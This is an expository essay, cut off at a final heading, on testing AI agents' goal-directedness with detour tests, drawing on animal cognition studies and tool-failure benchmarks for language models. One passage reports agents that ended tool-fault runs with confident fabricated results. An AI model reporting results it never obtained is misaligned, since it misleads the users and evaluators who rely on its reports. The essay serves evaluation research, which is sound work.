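# Testing Ability Before Concluding That an AI Agent Lacks a Goal

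## What a failed detour can and cannot show

In a detour test, an experimenter blocks the usual way to something an agent seems to be after, leaves another way open, and watches whether the agent takes it. An agent here is any system that takes a series of actions in an environment, such as an animal, a robot, or a language model that calls software tools. Psychologists have run detour tests on animals for more than a century, and AI researchers now run similar tests on language models. If the agent reroutes, reaching the same goal by the other way, that is some evidence that the goal was guiding it, but a failure is much harder to interpret.

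In *The Mentality of Apes*, which draws on experiments from around 1914, the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler describes a dog that stood at a wire fence while he threw food over it. When the food landed some way off, she immediately ran round the fence to it. When he dropped the food just on the other side, directly in front of her, she kept pushing at the wire with her nose and did not leave the spot. Köhler suspected that the nearness of the food, together with its smell, had blocked the idea of going round. Later work supports him on distance. *The detour paradigm in animal cognition* (Kabadayi, Bobrowicz and Osvath, 2017), a review of the field, lists chickens, toads, macaques and human infants among the subjects that find a detour easier when the goal is further away.

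The dog faced the same fence both times and was equally able to walk round it. Nobody would say that she failed because she had stopped wanting food.

Experimenters block the route because a goal and a habit produce the same behaviour on an open one. A dog that walks straight to its bowl may be heading for the food or just following its usual path. A stone rolling downhill also reaches the bottom, but the first wall it hits stops it for good. If an agent changes its path and still arrives at the same end, that end explains its behaviour better than any one path does. The experimenter hopes to find a stable objective, a goal that keeps guiding the agent's choices when routes, surroundings and distractions change. One successful detour is a small piece of evidence for such an objective.

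For a language model, the obstacle is often a broken tool. For example, the tool an agent normally uses to look up a figure may time out when a second tool could supply the same figure. Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function Calling*, built 1,106 tasks in which tools fail or mislead, and checked that each task still had at least one working path to the answer. The best of the twelve models they tested, all since overtaken by newer ones, solved 51%. After a first failed call, the models most often called the same tool again, in 44% to 76% of cases depending on the model. This looks a lot like a failed detour, although retrying is the right move in some of these tasks.

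The team then tested five models on 200 of the tasks and, whenever a model failed, told it briefly what was wrong with the tools. Accuracy rose by 25.5 to 35.5 percentage points, roughly 60% to 80% of the accuracy lost to the faults. Ten extra rounds of work without the hint raised it by only 3.5 to 11.5 points. Most of these failures therefore probably happened because the model had not worked out what had gone wrong, and they are poor evidence that it did not care about the task.

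### Eight reasons for one failure

The dog and the models got stuck for different reasons, and there are others. An agent that does not take an open detour may have failed because:

- It did not perceive the obstacle.
- It did not know that there was another route.
- It knew the route but could not carry out an action that the route required.
- It could not suppress the blocked action, which is a lapse of inhibitory control, the ability to hold back a strong but useless response.
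- It judged that the detour would cost more than the goal was worth.
- It took the obstacle as a prohibition and stopped out of compliance.
- It was pursuing a different goal, one that the detour did not serve.
- It had no stable goal.

Only the last two reasons mean that the agent lacks the goal. The reason about cost concerns how strongly the agent holds the goal, and the rest could apply no matter how strongly it does.

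All of these are plausible. *A Detour Task in Four Species of Fishes* reports that some birds do not treat upright things such as blades of grass as obstacles. It also describes an older experiment in which dogs and squirrels had to get round a pole to reach food. The dogs pulled at the leash, whimpered and in some cases fell asleep. The squirrels, which make detours every time they move between branches, solved the problem immediately. For language models, *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) lists overlooked observations, repeats of failed actions, and failure to backtrack, and links each kind of failure to an ability that may have broken down.

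Prohibition deserves more attention in tests of software agents than it gets in animal work, because many of the obstacles a software agent meets are instructions to stop. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) compares three errors. The agent should retry after a temporary outage, correct the request if a field is empty, and stop and tell the user if it is refused for lack of permission. An evaluator who scored that stop as weak pursuit of the goal would be penalising correct behaviour. *Bench2Robust* (2026) builds the same distinction into its test episodes, so it is clear in advance whether the agent should retry, switch tools or give up.

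Woo's team also found an effect similar to the one in Köhler's fence experiment. In tests of 13 small and medium-sized open models, moving the feedback to a different place in the conversation changed the models' next action, even though its wording stayed the same.

### Competence, performance and motivation

Cognitive scientists call what the dog could do her competence and what she did her performance. Competence is the underlying knowledge or capacity, and performance is what a system does with it on a particular occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that people who compare humans with machines should use the distinction as developmental psychologists do. A baby who lets go of a favourite toy may know that things fall but have poor control of its hands. Psychologists therefore devised a test that doesn't require infants to use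 their hands. They showed infants objects resting on a surface and objects floating in mid-air, and the infants stared longer at the floating ones, as if surprised.

A subject may still fail a fairer test. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers never learn to speak, but this might be because of their vocal tract. So researchers had a human family raise a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and taught him American Sign Language. He picked up some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. Firestone concludes that one may now feel safer in saying that chimpanzees lack the competence for language. Nim's failure is stronger evidence than the earlier one because the vocal tract can't explain it. Every control in a detour test is likewise meant to rule out another explanation for failure.

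Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a language model lacks a competence whenever it fails a test of that competence. This assumption ignores auxiliary factors, which affect the result but aren't part of what the test is meant to measure. One of their examples comes from Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank, who compared two ways of testing a model's grammar. A researcher can ask the model which of two sentences is better English, or can compare the probabilities the model assigns to them. Comparing probabilities often gives better results, because answering the question also requires skill at judging sentences, which a model with good grammar may lack.

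Köhler had made a similar complaint about the American psychologist Edward Thorndike, who tested dogs and cats and came to a low opinion of their minds. Köhler thought the tests were so hard that the animals were bound to do badly, and that parts of the apparatus were out of their sight. The animals did fail the tests, but those failures did not justify general claims about what dogs and cats lack.

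The same mistake can be made about goals as about abilities. Millière and Rathkopf mention the mirror test, which measures whether an animal recognises itself by whether it responds to a mark on its body that it sees in a mirror. An animal that leaves the mark alone may still recognise itself and simply not want to remove it. A detour test is meant to measure motivation instead, but an animal that wants the food may fail because of limits in its perception, knowledge or self-restraint. Concluding that it did not want the food because it did not go round is auxiliary oversight about motivation. Hardly anyone would make this error with the dog, because she was straining at the wire, but it is easier to make with a language model that calls a broken tool six times and then gives up.

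Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* that success at a task is better evidence of capability than of goal-directedness. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities towards a given goal. An agent that measures blocks badly will build a poor tower, but it can still be fully goal-directed if it makes full use of the little skill it has. Their score therefore compares what the agent achieved with what separate tests of its abilities predict.

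*Just aware enough* (2026) reports a definition by Harding and Sharadin under which a model has a capability if, under suitable conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries". But if trying is in turn defined as using an ability, the definitions are circular, and a failure on a separate test of ability is as ambiguous as the failed detour, because the agent may have lacked the ability or may not have tried. Reliable successes avoid this problem because they show that the agent has the skill, provided that they are genuine.

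### When success misleads

The standard illustration of that proviso is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to answer arithmetic questions, read clocks and recognise playing cards, all by tapping a hoof. Melanie Mitchell recounts in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that observers first suspected a trick by the trainer. But Hans could perform with the trainer absent, and an official study in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested Hans with questioners who did not know the answer, and with questioners whose faces he could not see. Hans failed in both cases. He had been using small changes in the questioner's expression to tell when to stop tapping, and he could still detect them when Pfungst tried to suppress his own.

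Hans had a real skill, but it was not the one his audience saw. *Position: Principles of Animal Cognition for LLM Evaluations* (Rane et al., 2025) describes a subtler case. Chimpanzees picked the picture that matched a sample more than 90% of the time. Further controls showed that they had learned 17 separate rules about which picture to choose when, and had no general idea of matching.

Detours can mislead in this way too. Köhler's hens zigzagged in front of a fence until chance brought them to a place from which the way round was short. He thought an observer could tell such luck from a real solution, which runs in one smooth movement from start to goal. He may be right about hens, but a smooth run does not show what produced it. Kabadayi and colleagues cite an experiment that gave robots a detour test designed for chicks, in which the robot had to turn away from the goal and choose among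 four compartments. Of 24 robots, 22 chose a correct one, and none had a built-in map or any other internal representation of where the goal was. Passing the test therefore does not require such a representation, although chicks may still have one.

Language models can also look successful by reporting a result they never obtained. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) tested agents on 30 tasks with deliberate tool faults and alternative ways to recover. The agents recovered correctly in 19% to 68% of cases, and 6% to 26% of the runs with faults ended in a confident fabrication. An evaluator who checked only whether the agent continued after the fault and gave an answer would count these fabrications as detours.

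If an evaluator can always attribute a failure to some missing ability, no result will ever count against the goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises this objection to definitions that judge an agent relative to the best it could do. Under such definitions, if a mouse's abilities are limited enough, its random wandering is indistinguishable from pursuing cheese. An evaluator who attributes a failure to inability therefore needs separate evidence for that, just as one who attributes it to indifference does.

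### What to borrow from animal research, and in what order

*Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) argues that researchers who study animal minds have dealt with both errors for decades and that AI researchers should adopt their methods. Its example of underrating an animal is again a dog. Early studies concluded that dogs cannot keep track of hidden objects, because they lost track of a reward that the experimenter moved out of sight inside a container. But the container had distracted the dogs, and they were tracking it instead of the reward. The paper's parallel for language models is arithmetic. A model reads text in chunks, so "100" may be a single symbol, while long numbers are split awkwardly. When researchers reduce that problem, the models' arithmetic improves greatly.

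To guard against both errors, Rane and colleagues add the rule that experimenters should be adversarial towards the theory and never towards the subject. Experimenters should look hard for other explanations of a success, and should also make sure that lack of motivation, fear of novelty or poor eyesight does not decide the result. Rane and colleagues concede that some people think language models are too unlike any animal for the comparison to be worthwhile. This objection seems weak for detour tests, because a control can rule out an explanation without assuming that a model resembles a dog. However, the list of explanations worth ruling out does change. Unlike a dog, a model can fail because of its harness, the software that shows it observations, records its history and carries out its actions.

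Capability controls are added test conditions that show whether the agent has each ability the main test needs. (The term here does not refer to restricting or overseeing an AI.) Most are modeled on controls that animal researchers developed. An evaluator of an AI agent first checks that the agent reaches the goal when nothing is in the way, that the obstacle leaves another route open, and that the agent is allowed to use that route. The evaluator then tests the detour skill on its own, with the rest of the task removed or already solved, before checking whether the agent registers the obstacle and can carry out each action the detour needs. Only after these checks does it become informative to vary how noticeable the obstacle and the goal are, as Köhler did when he dropped the food close to the wire, and to find out why an agent keeps repeating a blocked action. The evaluator can use the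 results to work out how often the agent should succeed if it fully used its abilities, and compare that with how often it does. A shortfall is the first result that bears directly on the agent's goals, but the evaluator still has to decide whether it comes from an ability the tests missed, weak pursuit of the goal, another goal, or no stable goal.

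## How animal researchers control for ability in detour tests

Much of the argument about ability in detour tests concerns the cylinder task, in which an animal has to get food out of a tube. Loyant, Collins and Joly (2025), in *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*, reviewed 143 papers and found that nearly a third of them used this task or a variant of it, more than used any other test. The tube is open at both ends and lies across the animal's path, so the animal has to go round to one end and reach in. Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, ran it with birds as follows:

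1. Each bird got used to an opaque tube in its aviary.
2. An experimenter put food in the middle of the opaque tube while the bird watched. To go on to the test, the bird had to reach in through an open end at its first attempt in four out of five trials in a row.
3. The next day a transparent tube replaced the opaque one for ten trials. The bird scored a success if it first reached in through an open end, and an error if it first touched the front of the tube. It got the food eventually in either case.

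The opaque trials control for ability. A bird that passes them wants the food, knows the way in and can make the movements. If it then bumps into the transparent tube, researchers conclude that it could not resist going straight for the food it saw. In their review of detour research, Kabadayi and colleagues call this a mismatch between knowing and acting. One finding that supports this interpretation is that human infants go through a period when they get round an opaque barrier more easily than an identical transparent one.

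However, besides making the food visible, a transparent tube may be the animal's first encounter with glass or plastic. An animal new to these materials has no reason to expect that it can't reach through them, so it may peck the tube out of ignorance.

The review also describes an experiment with marmosets that shows an animal can fail at this step for two reasons. Monkeys with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex did badly at reaching round a transparent box, but overcame the problem after long training with an opaque one. Monkeys with damage to the lateral prefrontal cortex learned the detour on the opaque box and then had trouble applying it to the transparent box. The researchers thought the orbitofrontal damage impaired restraint and the lateral damage impaired the monkeys' ability to transfer what they had learned. An experimenter who only counted errors at the transparent box could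 not have told the two groups apart.

### Comparing species

Differences in experience matter most when researchers compare animals with very different histories. In *The Evolution of Self-Control*, MacLean and colleagues (2014) tested 567 animals from 36 species on the cylinder and A-not-B tasks. In the A-not-B task, an animal repeatedly finds food under container A, then watches the experimenter move the food to container B. It makes an error if it still searches under A. Absolute brain size best predicted a species' performance. On the cylinder task, chimpanzees made no errors, orangutans succeeded in 99% of trials, and dogs in 79%.

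Only seven of the 36 species were birds, so Kabadayi and colleagues gave the cylinder task to three more, all from the crow family. The five ravens succeeded in every trial, the ten jackdaws in 97% of trials and the ten New Caledonian crows in 92%. These scores match those of the great apes, although a chimpanzee's brain is about 26 times the size of a raven's. Among birds alone, species with larger brains still tended to score better. *Self-control has a social role in primates* notes that in the original data the link between brain size and score is significant for monkeys and apes but not for other mammals.

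The crow researchers also obtained the trial-by-trial results for the seven bird species in the earlier study. Four of these species, including zebra finches and song sparrows, improved over the ten trials. This suggests that they started with too little experience of the task, in which case their early errors are weak evidence about their restraint. The ravens, jackdaws and crows had all encountered transparent surfaces since they were young and did not improve, though their scores were already so high that they had little room to.

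The apes may have had the same advantage. Van Horik, Langley and colleagues (2018) point out in *Do detour tasks provide accurate assays of inhibitory control?* that captive apes may do many experiments in a lifetime, typically with the experimenter behind a transparent barrier. So the comparison between species could partly reflect how much experience each had with transparent barriers.

Scoring was also a problem, because in some of the crow family's few errors the birds nudged the tube or seemed to be examining how it was attached, rather than trying to grab the food through the wall. Tube size also matters. Bobrowicz and Osvath (2018) found in *Cats Parallel Great Apes and Corvids in Motor Self-Regulation* that cats can match the apes on large tubes but do worse on small ones.

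### The pheasant experiment

Van Horik and colleagues measured several of these influences in one experiment. They hatched 200 pheasants in incubators and raised them in the same conditions, which let them control what each bird had seen before the tests. Their analysis covers the 81 birds that took part in every trial.

Each bird did two detour tasks. In one it had to put its head into the opening of a cylinder, and in the other it had to walk round a barrier. To counterbalance the order, the team started one group of birds with the cylinder and the other with the barrier. For each task, a bird had four trials with an opaque version and, the next day, three with a transparent one.

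In every trial, one mealworm lay unobstructed in front of the apparatus, and the bird could reach another only by taking the detour. The team recorded how long the bird took to get each worm and how often it pecked at the apparatus.

The free worm is an easy and effective control, because a bird that isn't hungry or is afraid of the apparatus should be slow to take it. The birds took the free worm about as quickly in front of the transparent apparatus as in front of the opaque one, but they were slower to reach the worm inside and pecked much more when the apparatus was transparent. Loss of appetite or fear of a new object therefore can't explain the extra errors.

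The team tested persistence separately. They put about 70 live mealworms under a clear lid that the birds couldn't remove and counted each bird's pecks for one minute in the morning and one minute in the afternoon. The birds averaged 50 pecks the first time and 14 the second. Those that pecked most in the morning also tended to peck most in the afternoon, so the test measured a fairly stable difference between birds.

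Experience with transparent objects improved performance. On their first transparent trial, birds that had already done the other task pecked less and reached the worm sooner than birds that had not. The team varied which task came first, so the difference can't be explained by the second task being easier. The experienced birds were a few days older. The team thought this was unlikely to matter, but suggested adding a group that first encounters a transparent object at the later age. The experienced birds also took the free worm faster, so some of their advantage may have come from being more comfortable in the test arena.

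Birds' scores on the two tasks were barely related. If both tasks measure inhibitory control, a bird that pecks a lot at the barrier should also peck a lot at the cylinder, but the correlation between the two peck counts was only 0.12, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and it could easily have arisen by chance. The time birds took to reach the worm was more consistent, with stable differences between birds accounting for about a quarter of the variation. The team suggest that this consistency may reflect motivation. *Measures of Dogs' Inhibitory Control Abilities Do Not Correlate across Tasks* reports a similar lack of correlation in dogs.

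The most important result for judging goals is that more persistent birds, those that pecked more at the worms under the lid, also pecked more at the transparent detour apparatus. The birds that made the most errors may therefore have pursued the food hardest. If so, an evaluator who took each peck at the blocked route as a sign of a weak goal would have ranked the birds in the wrong order.

One weakness of this evidence is that pecking at worms under a clear lid is much like pecking at worms behind a clear wall, so a bird may do a lot of both because it is bad at holding back. The persistent birds were also no quicker to take the free worm, which they might have been if they were hungrier. However, the team cite a study in which North Island robins in poor condition did worse on a cylinder task, which fits the idea that hunger makes restraint harder. Whether a bird pecked because it was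 hungry or because it was bad at holding back, the pecks are not evidence that it didn't want the worm.

How able a bird appears also depends on the measure. Persistent birds pecked more than the others but took no longer to get the worm, so they score worse on errors but just as well on solution time.

In their review, Kabadayi and colleagues list eight factors that can change how well an animal does in a detour test. The pheasant experiment measured some of these factors and held others constant.

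| Factor | Effect on detours | How the pheasant experiment dealt with it |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility of the reward | A clearly visible reward makes the detour harder | Opaque and transparent versions of each task |
| Experience with transparent objects | Animals without it may not know that the barrier is solid | Controlled rearing, then two tasks in varied order |
| Motivation | The type of reward and the animal's physical state can change the result | Free worm, persistence test and a measure of body condition |
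| Fear of novelty | Frightened animals tend to do worse | Time taken to reach the free worm |
| Rearing | Animals raised in richer surroundings tend to do better | Same rearing conditions for all birds |
| Age | Young animals may lack the restraint or coordination | Birds of the same age |
| Distance to the goal | A more distant goal makes the detour easier | Same apparatus for all birds |
| Orientation of the barrier | Dogs and goats do better starting inside a V-shaped barrier than outside it | Same apparatus for all birds |

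Holding a factor constant makes comparisons between the birds fair, but it doesn't remove the factor's effect. If the worm had been so close to the wall that hardly any of the 81 birds could resist it, nearly all would have done badly, and the experimenters might have underrated pheasants in general.

### Learning a routine

The pheasants improved from trial to trial. They might have been learning restraint, or they might have been learning a movement, such as always going left. Van Horik, Beardsworth and colleagues tested the second possibility with a new group of pheasants in *Response learning confounds assays of inhibitory control on detour tasks* (2019).

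The birds first did the cylinder task. On the last opaque trial they pecked the tube less than once on average, and on the first transparent trial they pecked it 31 times. The team then trained them for ten trials with a transparent barrier. For 37 birds the barrier always stood on the same side of the chamber, so the same movement worked every time. For the other 25 it changed sides from trial to trial. All the birds then repeated the transparent cylinder task. Those trained with the fixed barrier made about 58% fewer pecks than before, while those trained with the moving barrier made about 4% more.

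The team conclude that a learned routine can raise a score that researchers usually attribute to restraint. But a routine may not have caused the whole difference. The moving-barrier birds pecked more from the first training trial, before the two kinds of training could have had different effects, so the groups may have differed by chance. The study also had no group without barrier training.

A further check gave little support to the explanation that the birds were following a fixed routine. After training, the team removed the transparent barrier for one trial but left its frame standing. A bird following a fixed routine should still have walked around the frame, but 70% of the fixed-barrier birds and 92% of the moving-barrier birds went straight through it to the food. Whether a bird took this shortcut was also unrelated to how much it improved at the cylinder.

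The experiment is better evidence that the kind of practice matters than that a routine explains why. It also complicates the earlier finding about experience, because it suggests that more contact with transparent objects does not always help. The moving-barrier birds had ten more trials with a transparent object and did not improve at the cylinder.

The researchers hatched 126 chicks but analysed only the 62 that got the worm in every trial of every task. They left out birds that pecked at the apparatus but never reached the food, because such a bird might lack experience rather than restraint. This makes the remaining errors easier to interpret, since every bird in the analysis had shown that it could do the tasks. However, the results don't cover the birds that had the most trouble.

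### The case for keeping the tests

Loyant and colleagues accept most of these criticisms but think better design can answer them. They call the general difficulty "task impurity", meaning that no task draws on only one ability. A cylinder score depends on learning, attention, motivation and experience as well as restraint. They think some impurity may be unavoidable and look for ways to reduce it.

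Their review also shows that the evidence on agreement between tasks is more mixed than the pheasant results suggest. In the comparison of 36 species, those that did well on the cylinder task also tended to do well on the A-not-B task, but other researchers found no such relation when they reanalysed the same data animal by animal. In a study of 552 dogs, the cylinder task and two other detour tasks seemed to reflect something in common. Results over time are also mixed. Australian magpies that did well on the cylinder task as juveniles also did well as adults, but North Island robins did not repeat their scores after a year.

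Two tasks that measure the same ability can also correlate weakly if animals' scores on either one vary a lot from day to day. Loyant and colleagues therefore want researchers to test the same animals twice on one task before drawing conclusions from a comparison of two tasks. The pheasants' low correlation may mean that the cylinder and barrier tasks measure different things, or only that a count of pecks is a noisy measure.

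They also recommend that researchers first check the pattern of errors. A test of restraint has to tempt the animal into a particular mistake, and that mistake should become more common as the temptation grows. In the A-not-B task, for example, researchers can add a third container that never holds food to distinguish lapses of restraint from random searching. An animal that goes back to A is repeating an old response, while one that looks in the third container is making some other kind of error. According to Kabadayi and colleagues, the 36-species study used three containers but counted every wrong choice as a failure of restraint.

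In *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, Soravia, Ashton and colleagues (2022) used several safeguards when testing 38 wild pied babblers, a southern African bird. None of the birds had encountered a transparent barrier before. The team weighed each bird within four hours before its test and timed how quickly it approached. On the first trial, they let the bird peck the barrier and still get the worm, so it could discover the barrier. They then counted how many trials it needed to make six correct detours in a row. Under this scoring, a persistent bird that pecks thirty times in one trial gets the same score for that trial as a bird that pecks once.

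This scoring method greatly reduces the effect of persistence but increases the effect of learning, since a fast learner will reach six in a row sooner. The babblers' scores on the detour task and two learning tasks were correlated, with one common factor accounting for about 60% of the variation. This result is encouraging for measuring general ability but less helpful for isolating restraint, since a shared mechanism such as learning could itself produce a common factor, as Soravia and colleagues note.

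Another possible repair, suggested by the Kabadayi review, is to use tasks in which a direct attempt loses the reward. An animal that bumps into a transparent cylinder still gets the food, so it has little reason to hold back. In the swing-door task, the food stands behind one of two doors, and pushing that door knocks the food out of reach, so the animal has to reach in through the other door. According to Loyant and colleagues, great apes succeed in about 24% of trials on this task, although they are nearly perfect on the cylinder. The swing door may simply be harder to understand, so the gap can't be attributed to the risk of losing the food alone. But an ape's near-perfect cylinder score clearly does not mean that it will hold back in every detour test.

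### Successes that need an explanation

Recent work on elephants shows how researchers now apply these controls, and how cautious they have become about a pass. Hope, Jacobson and colleagues (2026), in *Asian elephants (Elephas maximus) demonstrate inhibitory control in a detour task*, tested 16 elephants in Thailand, probably none of which had experience with transparent materials. In an earlier A-not-B test, all five Asian elephants had failed. Hope and colleagues doubt that this test suited them, because it requires an animal to watch a human hand, and elephants rely more on smell, hearing and touch than on sight. (New Caledonian crows did better on the A-not-B task after training to follow hand movements.)

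The researchers fixed an opaque box to a tree at each elephant's eye level, with fruit inside and one side open. Each elephant had four trials to learn to reach round into the opening, and two of the 16 needed extra sets of trials before they were quick enough to go on. The team then switched to a transparent box with holes in the front, so the elephants could see and smell the fruit straight ahead. After first touching the box, the elephants took an average of 1.5 seconds to reach into the opening on the last opaque trial and 1.2 seconds on the first transparent one.

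Hope and colleagues think the elephants were more likely repeating a movement they had just learned, and feeling little pull towards the front of the box, than showing the excellent restraint that such a good result is usually taken to show. The elephants had not made the characteristic error, so they may have had no impulse to hold back. They did seem to notice that the box was now transparent, since they kept their trunks inside it for longer.

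The team then turned the box so the opening faced a new direction. The average time to find it rose from 2.2 to 8.2 seconds, then fell as the elephants practised. Hope and colleagues take this as evidence that the elephants had to suppress the old movement and eventually did. But the longer time is only partial evidence about restraint, because an elephant that doesn't know where the new opening is also needs time to look for it, even if it feels no urge to use the old one.

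Two of their other controls are easier to interpret. The first tested whether the elephants were finding the opening by smell, without learning a detour. When the opening first faced left or right, no elephant reached directly into it, so smell was not guiding them there from a distance. The second tested whether slower trunks could explain why older elephants took longer when the box turned. The researchers accounted for how long each elephant had needed on the trial just before, and the effect of age remained.

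Habit can lead an animal around a barrier as well as into one. More than a century ago, Edward Thorndike found that chickens that had used a detour 75 to 80 times tended to ignore a shortcut he later opened. Dogs often do the same. An animal's first successful detour may show flexibility, but by the eightieth the detour has become its usual route. An experimenter has to change the route again to find out whether the goal still guides the animal's path.

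Even success on the first attempt may have a simpler cause than it seems. Richard Walker and Orazio Miglino's robots passed the four-compartment test for chicks without keeping the goal's position in mind. They explored and responded to what their sensors picked up, while the layout of the box constrained their movements. Researchers had usually taken success on this test to mean that the animal kept the goal's position in mind, because the goal is out of sight when the animal chooses.

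Two of the four compartments lead to the goal, so random choice would have succeeded only about half the time, far less often than the robots did. The design controls for luck, but it can't distinguish an animal that remembers where its goal is from one whose way of moving happens to take it there. The Kabadayi review recommends testing for memory by controlling for landmarks and for the animal's ability to keep track of its own movements. It also suggests watching the animal at the point of choice on its first trials, because rats facing a similar choice for the first time often stop and look back and forth before they pick a path.

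## Setting an obstacle that has a permitted way round

An evaluator of an AI agent first needs a version of the task with nothing in the way, like the pheasants' free worm. This open-route baseline keeps the goal, tools and instructions of the main test and removes only the obstacle. If an agent fails half the time with the route open and half the time with it blocked, there is no sign that the obstacle made a difference.

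The baseline also shows which route to block. An agent may have several routes to a goal, and an obstacle on one it never takes tests nothing. *Bench2Robust* has this weakness in the episodes meant to make an agent switch tools. The software randomly blocks one of two equivalent paths, so an agent that prefers the other can finish without a detour.

One run of the open task is not enough to establish ability, because an agent's results can vary between runs. *OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI systems as personal assistants in simulated worlds that each lasted 60 days, and ran every world three times. In 301 cases, a model had the key facts and identified the problem in time in all three runs. It completed the task in only one or two of the runs in 119 of these cases, and in none of them in 39. An evaluator who compared a single open run with a single blocked run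 could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the obstacle. If the evaluator keeps only the tasks that the agent solved once, some of those successes will have been lucky, so it is safer to select the tasks first and then run fresh open trials alongside the blocked ones.

The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Run the open task several times, and record how often the agent succeeds and which route it takes.
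2. Block that route for the rest of the run. If the fault clears after a call or two, an agent that simply repeats itself will get through.
3. Confirm that another route reaches the goal with the tools the agent has and the steps it has left when it meets the obstacle.
4. Tell the agent whether it may use other routes, and that it may report that the task can't be done.
5. Run a further version in which no route is left.

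Step 3 is easy to get wrong because a permitted route may need more steps than the agent has left. To avoid this, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, laid out each task as a diagram of tool calls and listed every valid path through it before writing the user's request. Their longest path takes 15 calls and the agents had 25 steps, which leaves some room for a failed attempt.

Zhang and colleagues instead checked afterwards whether their tasks could be solved. Five of the systems failed 24 of the 192 tasks in every run, suggesting that these tasks might be impossible. The team followed the intended procedure for all 24, plus one more, and the simulation accepted a solution each time. Each check started from a fresh copy of the world, so the checks show that a solution exists, but not that an assistant busy with other work had time for it.

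### Hell or High Water

*Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) presents the test of language models closest to a classic detour experiment. The test has 4,450 functions, which are small programs an agent can call to look things up, and 830 questions about the contents of databases. Every question has at least two solutions that share no functions.

For example, one question asks which employees report to Shelley and what they earn. The agent can use a single function that takes a manager's first name and returns that list, or it can use one function to find Shelley's employee number and another to find who reports to that number. Wang and colleagues produced these alternatives automatically from database queries that contain a smaller query, turning both the whole query and its parts into functions.

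The functions have uninformative names such as "function_987", so an agent can't guess what they do or rely on having met similar code in training. It has to search for functions by topic, read their descriptions and write code that calls them. The first time it calls a function that belongs to a solution, the software disables that function and returns a message that it "is currently unavailable. Please try a different function." The agent therefore always meets the obstacle on the route it chose, and can tell from the message that it may try another.

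Wang and colleagues gave five models the same questions with and without the block:

| Model | Correct with the route open | Correct with the first function disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 64.1% | 35.3% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 64.0% | 38.9% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 42.3% | 23.3% |

Each model lost 36% to 45% of its accuracy. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the design is still useful.

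Gemini failed 489 questions with the block in place and about 237 in the baseline, where the route was open, so the obstacle accounts for only about half of its failures. An evaluator who had run only the blocked version would have attributed all 489 failures to the obstacle.

Many of the failures also had little to do with persistence. In 53% to 66% of the failed runs, depending on the model, a function the agent needed never appeared in its search results, so the agent did not know about the other route.

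To find out how much searching mattered, Wang and colleagues removed the search tool and listed the available functions in the instructions. They varied the number of distractors, functions that have no part in any solution. With only the three relevant functions listed, Qwen 2.5 lost little accuracy when one of them stopped working. With 81 functions listed, its accuracy in the same situation fell below 40%. Gemini's failures rose from 211 questions to 510 as the list grew from three functions to 81. Half of its failures with three functions came from trying the right function and not getting it to work, while more than half with 81 came from never using the right function, although it was listed.

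The goal, the obstacle and the way round were the same in all these versions. If the drop in accuracy measured how much a model cared about the answer, adding irrelevant functions should not have changed the drop so much.

The length of the remaining solution made less difference. Most models did about equally well whether it needed one function or several, and Llama 3.1 did much better with several (40.0% against 14.5%). However, a model's first choice determines which solution remains, so the two groups contain different questions and are not strictly comparable. Larger models were more accurate overall but not more resilient to the block.

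Some of the original questions were also ambiguous. When the researchers added clarifying hints, Qwen's accuracy under the block rose to 47.7%, while Llama 3.3's fell slightly to 36.5%. The obstacle still reduced each model's accuracy by about a third.

*Hell or High Water* has a baseline with the route open, a block on the route the agent is using, a guaranteed alternative and a clear message. It also controls for memorised solutions and for the number of distractors. It lacks a condition in which the agent has only the backup route from the start. Without this, an agent that can't combine two functions at all looks the same as one that gives up when its first plan fails. The test also has a version with no solution, but the instructions make its results hard to interpret.

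### Newer results on tool failure

More recent models still do much worse when a tool fails permanently. Zhu and colleagues tested models from the first half of 2026 on 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools. Like Wang's team, they made whichever of several interchangeable tools the agent picked fail. When all the tools worked, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of the tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro 71% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 70%. When a tool failed permanently and returned an error message, these rates fell to 27%, 30% and 35%.

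These losses are larger than those in *Hell or High Water*, but they don't show that newer models are worse at finding another route. In a quarter of the tasks, there is no alternative route, so the right response to a permanent fault is to stop and report it. The standard instructions required the agents to complete every part of the task and did not mention stopping, so an agent that kept going was arguably following them.

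In a second version, the instructions warned that tools might fail, mentioned that other combinations of tools might work, and told the agent to stop and report if none did. Success under permanent faults rose by about 12 percentage points for each of the three models. Part of the original shortfall therefore came from the instructions. The new version also advised the agent to check whether results made sense, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from permission to reroute or stop.

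Temporary faults caused much less trouble. With the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 75.5% of tasks in which a tool failed once with an error message, almost the same as with no fault. An evaluator who mixed temporary and permanent faults would overestimate the model's ability to reroute, since it can get past a temporary fault just by retrying.

Zhang and colleagues tested still newer models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Grok 4.6, and found that they handled some obstacles very well. In 225 cases, another party returned a request or only partly resolved it, and explained what to correct while there was still time. The agents sent an acceptable follow-up in every case, and 200 of the tasks then reached the intended outcome. The same models often failed when nobody told them what to do next. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to ask about a scheduling conflict on day 10, when the contact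 was unavailable. The contact was available again by day 15 and the deadline was day 22, but the agent never tried again.

### Why some tasks should have no solution

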